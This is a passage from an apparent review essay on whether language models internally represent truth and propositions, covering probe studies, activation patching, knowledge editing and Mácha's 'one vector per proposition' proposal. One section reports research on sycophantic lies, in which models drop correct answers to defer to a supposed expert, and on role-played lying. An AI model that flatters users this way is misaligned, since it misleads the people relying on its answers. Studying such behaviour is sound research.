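| Model | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
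|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training fixed the answers of four models. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the only two of the four with published checkpoints for each stage, supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The answers of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 didn't need fixing, and OLMo 3 became somewhat worse. The Gemma results are less certain because the base versions assigned only about a fifth to a quarter of their total probability to the words "True" and "False".

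Post-training made much less difference for affirmative statements about a wide range of facts. The base version of OLMo 2 scored 1.79 with its answers and 2.15 with the probe, so the answers already reflected most of what the probe could find. Laubrock concludes that post-training improves answers where they fall short of what a model represents, but not where the model lacks the knowledge. OLMo 3 was again an exception. Its answer and probe scores both declined, as we would expect if the model had lost some knowledge.

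### What the near-perfect probes found

Laubrock infers from the probe scores that every base model had already combined the fact with the negation, so post-training mainly changed the readout. The scores do not establish this, because he trained and tested the probes only on negated statements. Such a statement is true exactly when the city is not in the country, so a probe could get every one right by detecting whether the two are associated, as Bokaro and India are, and reversing the sign.

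In Bürger and colleagues' two-direction account, the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ alone would separate these statements, even if the general truth direction $t_G$ were zero. The results therefore show that the base models represented the relevant facts. It is still unclear whether they represented the truth of the negated sentences, at least for the models that answered badly.

A second test suggests that something besides the readout changed. Laubrock trained a probe on affirmative statements and tested it on negated ones in the same version of the model. In the base models, the probe tended to score false negated statements above true ones. After supervised fine-tuning, it tended to rank them correctly, with $d'$ rising from −1.28 to 0.69 in OLMo 2 and from −1.43 to 3.05 in Apertus. In the two-direction account, $t_G$ was shorter than $t_P$ before fine-tuning and longer afterwards.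 The near-perfect probes could not detect this change because true and false negated statements are separable both before and after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning may thus have created or strengthened a representation of whether the sentence is true, using facts that the model already represented. Creating this representation would add new content, while strengthening an existing one would change the encoding. A probe trained on the base models' activations for both affirmative and negated statements could help determine which happened, since association alone cannot classify both kinds.

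### Where the repair begins

To find the layers responsible, Laubrock used model stitching, which combines the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another. This is possible because both versions started from the same weights. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, which both have 32 layers, the repair remained when the first 8 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, but disappeared when the first 16 came from the base model. The weights that matter most for the repair are therefore in layers 9 to 16.

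He then patched activations from the post-trained version into the base version, separately for different parts of the prompt. The table gives the share of the difference between the two versions that the patch transferred. The question came first in the prompt, so "After the statement" means the instruction to answer with one word and the final "Answer:".

| Model | Layers | Patching the statement: largest effect | Patching after the statement: (nearly) full effect |
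|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 82% at layer 12 | 97% at layer 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 45% at layer 12 | 100% from layer 20 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 32 | 23% at layer 14 | 96% at layer 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 19% at layer 11 | 97% at layer 20 |

In Apertus, nearly all of the change was at the positions that produce the answer, as the readout account predicts. In OLMo 2, however, replacing the base model's layer 12 activations at the words of the statement with those from the fine-tuned model corrected most of the base model's wrong answers. All the later layers were still the base model's own, so its readout was good enough when given a better representation. The same thing happened when Laubrock put the statement before the question, so that the model processed the statement before the task. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how the model represented negated statements in general.

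The results for Gemma 3 4B show why it matters to patch in both directions. Putting the post-trained model's statement activations into the base model had little effect. But when Laubrock put the base model's statement activations into the post-trained model at layer 11, the post-trained model's sensitivity fell from 3.42 to 0.09. The post-trained model relied on the new representation of the statement, which the base model could barely use, so both the encoding and the readout had changed.

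In Gemma 3 12B, the layer 16 activations at the question and instructions, which came before the statement, transferred 90 per cent of the repair. At that layer, the difference was mostly in how the model represented the task before it read the statement.

In OLMo 2, ordinary post-training changed the middle-layer activations where researchers look for propositions. It made the model handle negation more accurately, and there is no sign that it disrupted the model's representation of facts about cities.

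### When post-training makes answers worse

Laubrock found the opposite effect when he asked the models whether a German text was by a person or an AI. The texts were short chat messages, segments of newspaper articles and textbook summaries. Probes separated the human and AI texts well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' answers were often near or below chance. Post-training lowered their sensitivity in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average over the six models. On the textbook summaries, Gemma 3 12B's sensitivity fell from 1.64 to 0.68.

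Good probe scores are weaker evidence that a model represents authorship than that it represents facts about cities. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 1.73 on the chats, better than the typical probe. The activations contained cues to authorship because the texts did, but this does not show that any model represented who wrote them.

The change again reached the positions after the text by the middle of the network. From layer 14 of 32 onwards in OLMo 2 and Apertus, exchanging the activations at the words of the text had no effect, while exchanging those after it transferred most or all of the difference. In the lower layers of Apertus, the text activations did contribute. Stitching suggested that the change occurs in early layers. On the summaries, the first 8 layers of fine-tuned Apertus were enough to remove the base model's ability to tell the classes apart. But some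 stitched models did better or worse than both of their source models, so stitching locates the change only approximately.

Laubrock also tested whether probes trained on one version of a model worked on the other. He re-centred and rescaled the activations first, so that a simple shift like the one in the table of toy activations would not lower the probes' scores. At the words of the text, $d'$ fell by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the end of the prompt, it fell by between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. New probes trained on the version being tested recovered much of this loss, but not always all of it. On the textbook summaries, new probes for Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.90 lower after post-training. The encoding at the end of the prompt had changed, and in some models linear probes could also find less information there.

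The clearest evidence that the readout can change by itself comes from an experiment by Laubrock, who fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 judgments about the authorship of news articles. The labels on these judgments were correct in one condition and random in another.

| Test texts | Answers after correct labels | Answers after random labels |
|---|---|---|
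| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Probes at the words of the text transferred between the base model and the fine-tuned models with almost no loss, so the training had barely changed how the models represented the texts. The training had changed how the models used those representations. A probe trained on news in the base model put the chats in the wrong order, because the features that distinguish AI news from human news do not distinguish the chats in the same way. After training with correct labels, the model's answers about individual chats followed that probe's scores with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. The model had learned to use a distinction it already represented, even for the chats, where that distinction led to wrong answers.

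The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 might explain why post-training helps with negation and hurts with authorship. It includes 2,685 requests to judge whether something is true or false, and Laubrock found none about whether a text was by an AI. But when he fine-tuned the model on a small sample of that data without the added judgments, its answers about authorship did not get worse in the way the official version's had, so the cause of the decline is still unknown.

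### Different kinds of truth and sycophantic answers

So far, "true" has mostly meant true of the world. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared five kinds of true and false statement:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides."
- Empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- Logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- Fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
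- Ethical: judgments of whether an action is wrong.

They also collected two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they recorded a model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message in which a supposed expert proposed an answer. They kept the cases where the model dropped its own answer for the expert's. For the second kind, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The researchers counted true statements as lies and false ones as honest, because the user would expect false statements.

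Probes trained at layer 33 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct each had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on. The probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on one another's statements, but they were close to chance on both kinds of lie, with an AUC of about 0.55. A probe trained on the role-play lies had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. This suggests that it had partly learned truth with the labels reversed, although a probe that had learned only this should have had an AUC close to 0.

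A single probe trained on all the data did well on all of it. Ying and colleagues conclude that directions with different degrees of generality coexist, and that poor transfer between two probes does not rule out a direction common to both. To separate the more general directions from the more specific ones, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. The first five directions all had high accuracy across domains. After the shared directions were removed, probes trained on one domain still worked in that domain but were near chance in others.

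A model may not use a general direction in this sense. Suppose it represented empirical truth in the first entry of an activation and logical truth in the second. A probe with $w = (1, 1)$ would classify both, even though the two representations were unrelated. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. In a smaller Llama model, they shifted activations at layer 15 along the directions they had found. Most of the domain-specific directions made correct answers more probable relative to incorrect ones, but the general direction made them less probable. The effects were small and did not reliably change the model's answers.

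Their work also shows why the angle between two probes can be misleading. They used a similarity that takes account of how the activations vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose that activations have a variance of 100 along their first entry and 0.01 along their second, and that the two entries are uncorrelated. The probes $w_A = (1, 10)$ and $w_B = (1, -10)$ have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.98, so they point in almost opposite directions. Yet $\cos_\Sigma$ is 0.98, because the entry on which they disagree hardly varies, and they give nearly the same classifications. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98 per cent of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

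Post-training made the representations of sycophantic lies less similar to those of other falsehoods. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion and the 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUC fell to 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. In the two Qwen models, the change appeared only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly. A probe trained directly on sycophantic lies still detected them almost perfectly in the 70B chat model, so the information remained, but its encoding had changed relative to the directions for ordinary truth.

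Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. It might, but the two differ in many other ways, and nobody has shown that bringing the directions back together reduces sycophancy. Sycophancy is also a different property from falsehood. A probe for sycophantic lies learns to detect that the model has abandoned its earlier answer, which may have been wrong. A model can defer to a supposed expert on a true proposition or a false one, so even a perfect representation of truth would not detect every case of deference.

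### Models trained to give wrong answers

A probe might show whether a model trained to answer wrongly still represents the right answers. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible but incorrect ones. Probes distinguished the activations of the two versions with an AUC of at least 0.9997. In the original models, probes separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of only about 0.72 to 0.84.

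In four of the five models, the probes reached a perfect score within the first three layers. This is suspicious because general truth directions for simple statements usually emerge only in the middle layers. Zolfaghari therefore trained two more versions of each model on random data unrelated to correct or incorrect answers. Probes told these versions apart just as easily, with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Fine-tuning changes a model's activations whatever the training data contains, and a probe that compares two fine-tuned models can succeed by detecting those changes.

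The direction that separated the control models had an average cosine similarity below 0.05 with the direction that separated the honest and dishonest versions. Zolfaghari takes this as some evidence that the two signals are distinct. But the work on kinds of truth shows that probes can classify in much the same way even when their ordinary cosine similarity is close to zero. Removing the control direction also made the probes less confident, though it did not change their near-perfect rankings.

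Rewording the questions lowered the AUC far more, to between 0.52 and 0.59, when Zolfaghari replaced words, changed the sentence structure or translated the questions into another language and back. A representation of whether an answer is correct should stay mostly the same when the question is paraphrased, so the probes had evidently learned something tied to the wording of the training questions. Their near-perfect scores are therefore very weak evidence about whether a model that gives wrong answers still represents the right ones.

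## Mácha's objection and his proposal for one vector per proposition

A language model hallucinates when it states a falsehood as though it were a fact. Jakub Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, argues that this happens mainly because current models have no internal representation of propositions. We can reconstruct his argument as five premises:

1. Neither training data nor prompts reliably mark which statements are true (the truth source problem).
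2. To avoid hallucination, a model must be able to represent truth, and therefore the propositions that are true or false. Current models cannot do this (the truth representation problem).
3. A proposition, in the relevant sense, is a discrete, recombinable unit that can be true or false. It has a definite truth value or probability, and someone can find and change it independently of other units. Training, architecture or added knowledge links it to a state of affairs that someone could check.
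4. The contents of the middle layers are not such units. They are entangled, so changing one changes others, and they drift under fine-tuning.
5. We can attribute beliefs only to a speaker who is mostly right and consistent by our own standards, and language models hallucinate too much to qualify.

Mácha concludes that each basic proposition should have a vector of its own, outside the middle layers.

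### Truth without labels

The truth source problem is real. Mácha reports that large collections of text from before 2020 usually called Pluto the ninth planet far more often than a dwarf planet. But people don't receive labelled truths either, and have to work out which sources to trust. Labels may not be necessary. In the toy network that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, true statements tended to occur near other true statements, and this was enough for the network to learn to separate them from false ones.

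Chalmers suggests that training rewards truth imperfectly. Post-training often favours true answers, and predicting the next word as well as possible may require mostly true beliefs about the world. Mácha objects that the most probable continuation can be false, so optimal prediction requires no beliefs about the world. His premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A good predictor has to call Pluto the "ninth planet" when continuing an old textbook and a "dwarf planet" when continuing a recent astronomy article, so it needs more than the most common phrase. Othello-GPT, which was trained only to predict moves, came to represent the board.

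Mácha also accepts that representing propositions would not be enough to prevent hallucination. A model that hallucinates may therefore still represent propositions, even if every model without them hallucinates. For example, probes still recovered most of the facts from the model that Feng and colleagues trained to answer questions wrongly. The case for the truth representation problem therefore has to rest on evidence about the representations themselves.

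### A definition that suits a database

Mácha places his definition in a tradition that identifies propositions by their roles as objects of attitudes, bearers of truth and contents of sentences. None of these roles requires propositions to be independently modifiable. Robert Stalnaker, whom he cites, treats a proposition as a function from possible worlds to truth values. On that view, the proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and over 300 metres tall can be true only in worlds where the tower is in Paris, so nobody could make it true while leaving the proposition that the tower is in Paris false.

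The requirement makes more sense for whatever stores a proposition. A database row that lists the Eiffel Tower's city as Rome is discrete and false, and an editor can correct it without changing any other row. Human beliefs may well fail this test, yet people still have true and false beliefs. Nobody knows how to find someone's belief about the tower in their brain and change it while leaving every other belief alone, and the brain may not store beliefs in a way that allows this. Being able to modify each proposition independently is useful in engineering, but we have no reason to require it of everything that can be true or false.

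Later in the paper, Mácha writes that current models represent atomic propositions but spread each one over a vast number of vectors. His objection is then to the format, in which no unit is dedicated to each proposition. This objection is much weaker than the Steven Pinker remark he begins with, that nothing in a model corresponds to a proposition. It also fits the evidence better, since models seem to represent "Greg lives in Italy" through matching labels at two positions.

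### When the middle layers take shape

Mácha writes that the middle layer is "constituted during post-training" by optimisation and model editing. This is wrong for the models in question. A transformer has middle layers before any training begins, and pretraining shapes their weights along with all the others. Meng and colleagues located facts in GPT models that had been pretrained but not post-trained or edited, so neither process created the pattern they found.

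Mácha also uses "middle layer" to mean a symbolic or reasoning layer, where he places fact-checking systems that break a model's output into separate claims and check each one. Those systems work on text that a model has already written, so their failures are not evidence about activations in the middle layers of a transformer.

Fine-tuning can cause drift, but post-training mostly preserved simple facts at the same layers and positions. In OLMo 2, it even improved how the middle layers represented negated statements. Mácha's evidence is stronger on how fine-tuning affects answers. He cites a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which models with a larger share of unfamiliar facts in their fine-tuning data hallucinated more, relative to what they originally knew. This is a real drawback of fine-tuning, but the models may have learned to answer whether or not they had the information,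 which could happen without any damage to their representations.

### Namibia, Windhoek and Moscow

Mácha's main example of entanglement comes from *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021). The model in that paper had answered that the capital of Namibia is "Namibia". According to Mácha, correcting this to "Windhoek" made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia.

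De Cao and colleagues present the Namibia edit as a success. According to their caption, it also corrects a reworded version of the question and "keeps the predictions from other facts the same". The edit could still lower Moscow's probability slightly while leaving it as the model's top answer, so the caption does not rule out a small drop. But they do not report such a drop as a harm, and they designed their method to prevent such side effects.

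The method uses a second network, which receives a question, the model's current answer and the desired answer, and calculates a change to the model's weights. Let $\theta$ be the original weights and $\theta'$ the edited ones. The second network learns to make the desired answer likely, subject to the constraint

$$\sum_{x'} \text{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x')\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x')\big) \le m.$$

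Here $x'$ ranges over other inputs, KL measures how far the edited model's probabilities differ from the original model's, and $m$ is a small margin. The constraint therefore limits changes to the probabilities of other answers as well as to which answer comes first.

The researchers tested the method on two small models, a BERT model fine-tuned for fact-checking and a BART model fine-tuned for answering questions. The table gives the share of other predictions that stayed the same after an edit.

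| Method | Fact-checking | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Their editor | 98% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 87% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning the first layer only | 99% | 91% |
| Their editor, limiting the change in weights instead | 45% | 47% |

The last row shows that the result depends heavily on what the training protects. When the researchers limited how much the weights changed, instead of how much the predictions changed, more than half of the other predictions changed. A high score can also mean that an edit achieved very little. In fact-checking, fine-tuning the first layer preserved nearly everything else, but only 42 per cent of reworded statements received the new label.

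Mácha could have found a better example in the work of Meng and colleagues, who applied the same editor to GPT-2 XL. After it changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in medicine, although it had called him an astronomer before the edit. On prompts about similar subjects, the correct object was more likely than the new one only 30.9 per cent of the time. But with ROME, a different editor, the model still placed Millikan in astronomy and scored almost as high as the unedited model on the same test, so much of this serious side effect came from the first editor rather than from how GPT-2 XL represents facts.

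### Which beliefs should change together

A good edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* criticises earlier tests because they mainly checked whether the model had adopted the new fact and whether similar predictions about other subjects had stayed the same.

De Cao and colleagues define the task in a way that allows an edit to have consequences, since an answer should change only if one of the revised facts influences it. But in practice they tried to preserve every prediction except those for rewordings of the edited question. A model could pass that test by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome and also in France.

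So the connections between representations should match the connections between facts. Mácha agrees, and requires independence only between propositions that are "independent in reality".

Even this is too strict for beliefs. Suppose a pupil learned every capital from one atlas and then finds that it is wrong about Namibia. Namibia's capital has no logical bearing on Russia's, but she now has a reason to trust the atlas less, so her confidence in Moscow could reasonably fall a little. A network's probabilities presumably change for other reasons after an edit, but a small fall in confidence about Moscow still would not show that the network had failed to represent two separate propositions.

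### How much error charity allows

Davidson's principle of charity is for an interpreter who knows neither what a speaker means nor what she believes. If she says "Es regnet" whenever it rains, the interpreter can conclude that the sentence means "it is raining" only by assuming that she is usually right about the weather. She can still make mistakes, but Davidson held that disagreement makes sense only against "a background of massive agreement", and that we have no reason to attribute beliefs to a creature we cannot interpret as largely consistent and right. Mácha argues that language models fail this condition because their outputs contain too much falsehood and incoherence.

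The principle sets no maximum error rate, and Mácha does not estimate how much of what models write is false. This would be hard to estimate because each error depends on many things the speaker gets right. Suppose a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. We can call this a mistake about Australia's capital because the model otherwise uses "Sydney" for a city, "Australia" for a country and "capital" for a seat of government. If those uses were as unreliable as the answer, we would not know what the answer meant. Similarly, a model that invents a biography can get every date wrong and still correctly place the person's birth before their schooling.

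Mácha also has to explain what a hallucination is. If models fail Davidson's condition, they are not saying anything, so they cannot be saying anything false. Mácha could reply that a sentence can be false in English even if nobody means anything by it, as with a misprint in a railway timetable. That would make his position consistent, but he would still need to show that models produce falsehoods often enough to rule out their having any beliefs.

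Chalmers replies that people also give many wrong answers. Mácha objects that people make mistakes within a system of beliefs that can justify what they say. He argues that a language model generates everything by the same statistical mechanism and has no separate belief state or means of justification that could fail. But the same mechanism often produces both true and false beliefs. For example, a frog's visual system makes it snap at both flies and bees. Mácha also assumes that the model's mechanism contains no states that work as beliefs, which the argument from charity was supposed to establish.

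Mácha's objection also doesn't account for Chalmers's distinction between wrong answers that stay the same and answers that change with the prompt. Chalmers compares the unstable cases to what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person has no definite belief but perhaps has beliefs relative to a context. If a model invents a different source every time we ask for one, it probably has no belief about the source, but it could still have a stable belief about the capital of France. Hallucination would then be a reason to deny a model beliefs on only some topics.

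Even if the argument from charity showed that a model has no beliefs, the model's activations might still have false content, because Chalmers's generalised attitudes do not require a rational agent.

### One vector for each atomic proposition

Mácha calls his remedy speculative. He presents it as a research programme and leaves open whether engineers could build it. He wants to represent propositions in what he calls the basic layer, by which he sometimes means the vectors that encode tokens and sometimes the model's weights. Ideally, each atomic proposition would have one vector there, at or near right angles to the others, and developers could change it without affecting the rest.

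The idea comes from logical atomism, which Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein developed early in the twentieth century. Russell's atomic facts are the simplest facts. Mácha prefers the version in Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, where propositions are atomic because they are independent, meaning that none follows from another. Any combination of truth values is therefore possible, so $n$ atomic propositions describe $2^n$ possible situations.

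Vectors at right angles have a similar kind of independence. Let $v_1, \dots, v_n$ be vectors of length 1, one for each proposition, and let $t_i$ be 1 if proposition $i$ is true and −1 if it is false. A model could represent a whole situation as the sum $s = \sum_i t_i v_i$. To check proposition $i$, it would calculate

$$s \cdot v_i = t_i + \sum_{j \ne i} t_j\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

If the vectors are at right angles, every dot product in the second term is 0 and the result is exactly $t_i$. Subtracting $2v_i$ from $s$ changes proposition $i$ from true to false and leaves the other results unchanged. But if $v_i$ and $v_j$ have a dot product of 0.1, the same subtraction also lowers the result for proposition $j$ by 0.2.

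The angles between the vectors matter only when a model adds the vectors together, as it does in the residual stream. If the vectors were stored in a table with one row for each proposition, developers could rewrite any row without affecting the others.

### Counting the directions

A space with $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ vectors at right angles to one another. If a weighted sum of such vectors is zero, its dot product with any one of them is also zero. That dot product equals the vector's weight times its squared length, so every weight must be zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and a $d$-dimensional space contains at most $d$ linearly independent vectors. Chalmers uses 10,000 as a round number for the dimensions of Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream. That would allow only 10,000 propositions, but there are 200,000 propositions of the form "person X lives in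 country Y" for just 1,000 people and 200 countries.

Allowing small overlaps makes an enormous difference. Choose $N$ vectors at random, with every entry either $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. The dot product of two of them is the average of $d$ random values of 1 and −1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such averages stray from zero, gives

$$P(|v_i \cdot v_j| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

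There are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than $\varepsilon$ is less than $N^2 e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. If that quantity is at most 1, at least one choice of vectors has no such pairs. The space therefore has room for at least

$$N = e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

vectors, rounded down to a whole number.

| Dimensions | Exactly at right angles | Overlap of at most 0.1 | Overlap of at most 0.2 |
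|---|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 5,120 | At least 362,000 | At least 10²² |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | At least 72 billion | At least 10⁴³ |

An overlap of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. However, a model cannot add all these vectors together and still read them individually. When $k$ random vectors are added in $d$ dimensions, their overlaps typically shift each result by about $\sqrt{(k-1)/d}$. In 10,000 dimensions, the shift is about 0.1 for 100 vectors, which is small compared with a result of 1 or −1. For 34 million vectors it is about 58, which makes the result useless.

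The sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, but only around 100 are active at a time, so it meets this limit. Mácha considers such autoencoders the closest approximation to his proposal, but points out that they reconstruct a model's representations afterwards and are not part of the model.

The structure of propositions is a harder problem than their number. Let $g$, $i$ and $f$ be vectors of length 1 for Greg, Italy and France, all at right angles. If a model represents "Greg lives in Italy" as $g + i$ and "Greg lives in France" as $g + f$, their cosine similarity is 0.5, because both include $g$. Giving every pair of person and country its own dimension would put the propositions at right angles, but would require 200,000 dimensions. Giving each proposition a random vector would take far fewer dimensions, but the vectors would not encode that both propositions are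 about Greg.

Mácha wants his units to be recombinable and assigns the connections between them to a higher level of the architecture. That level would have to do much of what the middle layers do now. It would also have to handle facts that first appear in a prompt. A stored list of propositions has no entry for a person first mentioned in the prompt, and a single token's embedding cannot contain a proposition that takes several words to state.

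### Red and blue

Wittgenstein gave up the idea of independent atomic propositions because of cases such as colour. A spot cannot be red all over and blue all over at the same time, so "This spot is red" excludes "This spot is blue", although neither seems to break down into anything simpler. Ten such propositions, one for each of ten colours, have 1,024 combinations of truth values, but only 11 are possible, because the spot has either one of the colours or none. According to Mácha, Wittgenstein first thought such cases might only show that the analysis was incomplete. He soon abandoned the search for a complete analysis and declared the idea of atomic propositions a mistake.

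The same problem affects the facts that researchers edit. The Eiffel Tower cannot be in both Paris and Rome, so the propositions that place it in each city are not independent. If their vectors are at right angles, adding the one for Rome does nothing to remove the one for Paris. Mácha hopes that models with billions of parameters make it worth looking for a deeper analysis again, but more parameters do not help with exclusion, because even two propositions can exclude each other.

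Recoding can make exclusive options independent. Eight shades can be numbered with three binary digits, and all eight combinations of digits are then possible. Similarly, ten binary digits could pick out one of 1,024 cities. But nobody would want to look up or correct a fact like "The third digit of the Eiffel Tower's city is 1", and changing that digit alone would assign the tower to an arbitrary city.

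Mácha allows for this difficulty by treating independence as an ideal to guide engineers, who might accept slightly dependent units in return for finer distinctions. This is sensible, but it weakens his case against the middle layers. If some dependence is acceptable, entanglement alone does not disqualify what has been found there, and researchers have to measure whether a change spreads to the right facts. They cannot yet test his alternative this way because, by his own account, no production model had one vector per proposition as of late 2025.

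## Tests for calling an internal state true or false

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) asks when a model's activations represent a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. Herrmann and Levinstein ask when an internal state is enough like a belief to count as one. Unlike Mácha's definition of a proposition, neither account requires being able to change each unit without affecting the others.

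### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding imagines that BERT, an early transformer, has learned to judge grammar but wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." In this example, a researcher suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if something in the model can represent a word's part of speech and get it wrong. Harding therefore sets three conditions for an activation to represent a property. Two are the information and use conditions that Millière and Buckner also describe. The third, misrepresentation, requires that the activation could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

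A successful probe is enough for the information condition. If $Z$ is the correct label and $h$ the activation, the information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. If half the words are nouns and half are verbs, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty. A probe that always gives the right label leaves none, so the activations carry the whole bit.

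These quantities are averages over many inputs. Harding points out that a single activation carries information only relative to a way of decoding it. Similarly, a red flag on a beach means danger only because a green one would mean that swimming is safe, but a particular red flag can still be wrong on a calm day. So a single activation could be false, but only because of how the network processes other activations at the same location.

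To test whether a model uses an activation's information about a property, a researcher reduces that information and checks whether the output gets worse. The edit must leave the activation's other information almost unchanged, which is hard. For example, if an edit meant to hide whether "man" is singular also garbles the model's analysis of the sentence structure, a wrong verb form in the output doesn't show that the model was using the noun's number.

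To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects the activation so that the output of every plausible probe moves closer to the true label. If the model's output improves, the original activation misrepresented the property. In the BERT example, changing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun instead of a verb should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

By this standard, however, an activation that only lacks information can wrongly count as false. If the activation favoured neither noun nor verb for "waltzes", the same correction might help just as much. Researchers therefore also need to check that the activation favoured the wrong label before they corrected it.

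The Othello experiments ran nearly this test in reverse, changing activations until they matched a false board. To find a natural error, researchers could collect positions where the championship model predicts an illegal move and a probe decodes the wrong state for a square, then change the activation to match the square's real state. If this improved the model's moves, and random changes of the same size didn't, the original activation was wrong about the board.

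An accurate representation can still lead to a bad output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of an accurate map of Toronto that reliably gets its user lost because the user consistently aligns it the wrong way round. Yetman argues that accuracy and inaccuracy explain nothing by themselves, and leaves misrepresentation out of the conditions for having a representation. That is reasonable if we only want to know whether a model has a representation. But a map can also be wrong about the streets however its user holds it, and we need an account of that kind of error to say whether an activation is false.

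The map shows a limit of Harding's test. If researchers have trained a model to answer wrongly, a more accurate activation might make it answer wrongly more often. They would have to judge improvement by how well the model did the task it had learned, not by whether its answers were true.

### Why truth requires the possibility of error

Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog that mistakes some bees for flies. If the frog's neural state represented whatever caused it, the frog would never be wrong, and calling the state true would tell us only that it had occurred. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses the possibility of error to distinguish representation from information. A rock and a thermometer both carry information about their surroundings, but only the thermometer can be wrong, because it has the function of showing the temperature.

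The belief that the Eiffel Tower is either in Paris or not in Paris cannot be false, but a person who holds it can use the same concepts to form a false belief. Harding's condition allows for such cases because it requires only that some activation in the pattern could be wrong.

The philosopher Fred Dretske defined information so strictly that it could never be false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains that, on his definition, a state carries the information that *p* only if *p* is certain given the state. To allow for error, Dretske fixed a state's content during a learning period, after which the state could occur even when *p* was false. This is hard to apply to language models, which make mistakes throughout training, so few of their states would ever meet his definition. Looser definitions require only that the state makes *p* more probable.

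Even then, we need a way to tell an error from a correct representation of something else. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for interpretability researchers, restates the frog's problem using someone who mistakes a cow for a horse at night. If correlation alone determined what a network's "horse" vector represents, the vector might mean "horse, or cow at night", and activating it for a cow at night would not be an error.

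The dialogue gives the usual answer, that the content depends on what training selected the vector to detect. A comment on it instead proposes using the network's later predictions to determine the content. If the network assigns a high probability to seeing a horse when the light comes on, it is wrong about the cow. If it assigns equal probability to brown fur and black-and-white patches, "horse, or cow at night" may accurately describe what the vector means.

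We can also use predictions to tell these possibilities apart in Othello. Suppose a probe reads E6 as black just after a move has turned the disc white. The activation may be wrong about the present colour, or it may correctly represent the colour before the move, which later layers then update. If it is wrong, changing it to represent white should improve the model's next move. If it represents the earlier colour, later layers would flip the white disc to black after this change, and the next move would get worse.

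This works only if researchers can change one property without changing the other. If they can't, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which property the activation represents.

*Use and usability* (2026) describes a definition of misrepresentation based on format. If a system can use only information that a linear decoder could extract, the mistakes of the best linear decoder may count as misrepresentations. This definition is risky when we don't know what format the system uses. For example, many mistakes made by the linear probes for black and white discs in Othello came from the choice of labels, not from the model.

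### What training selects for

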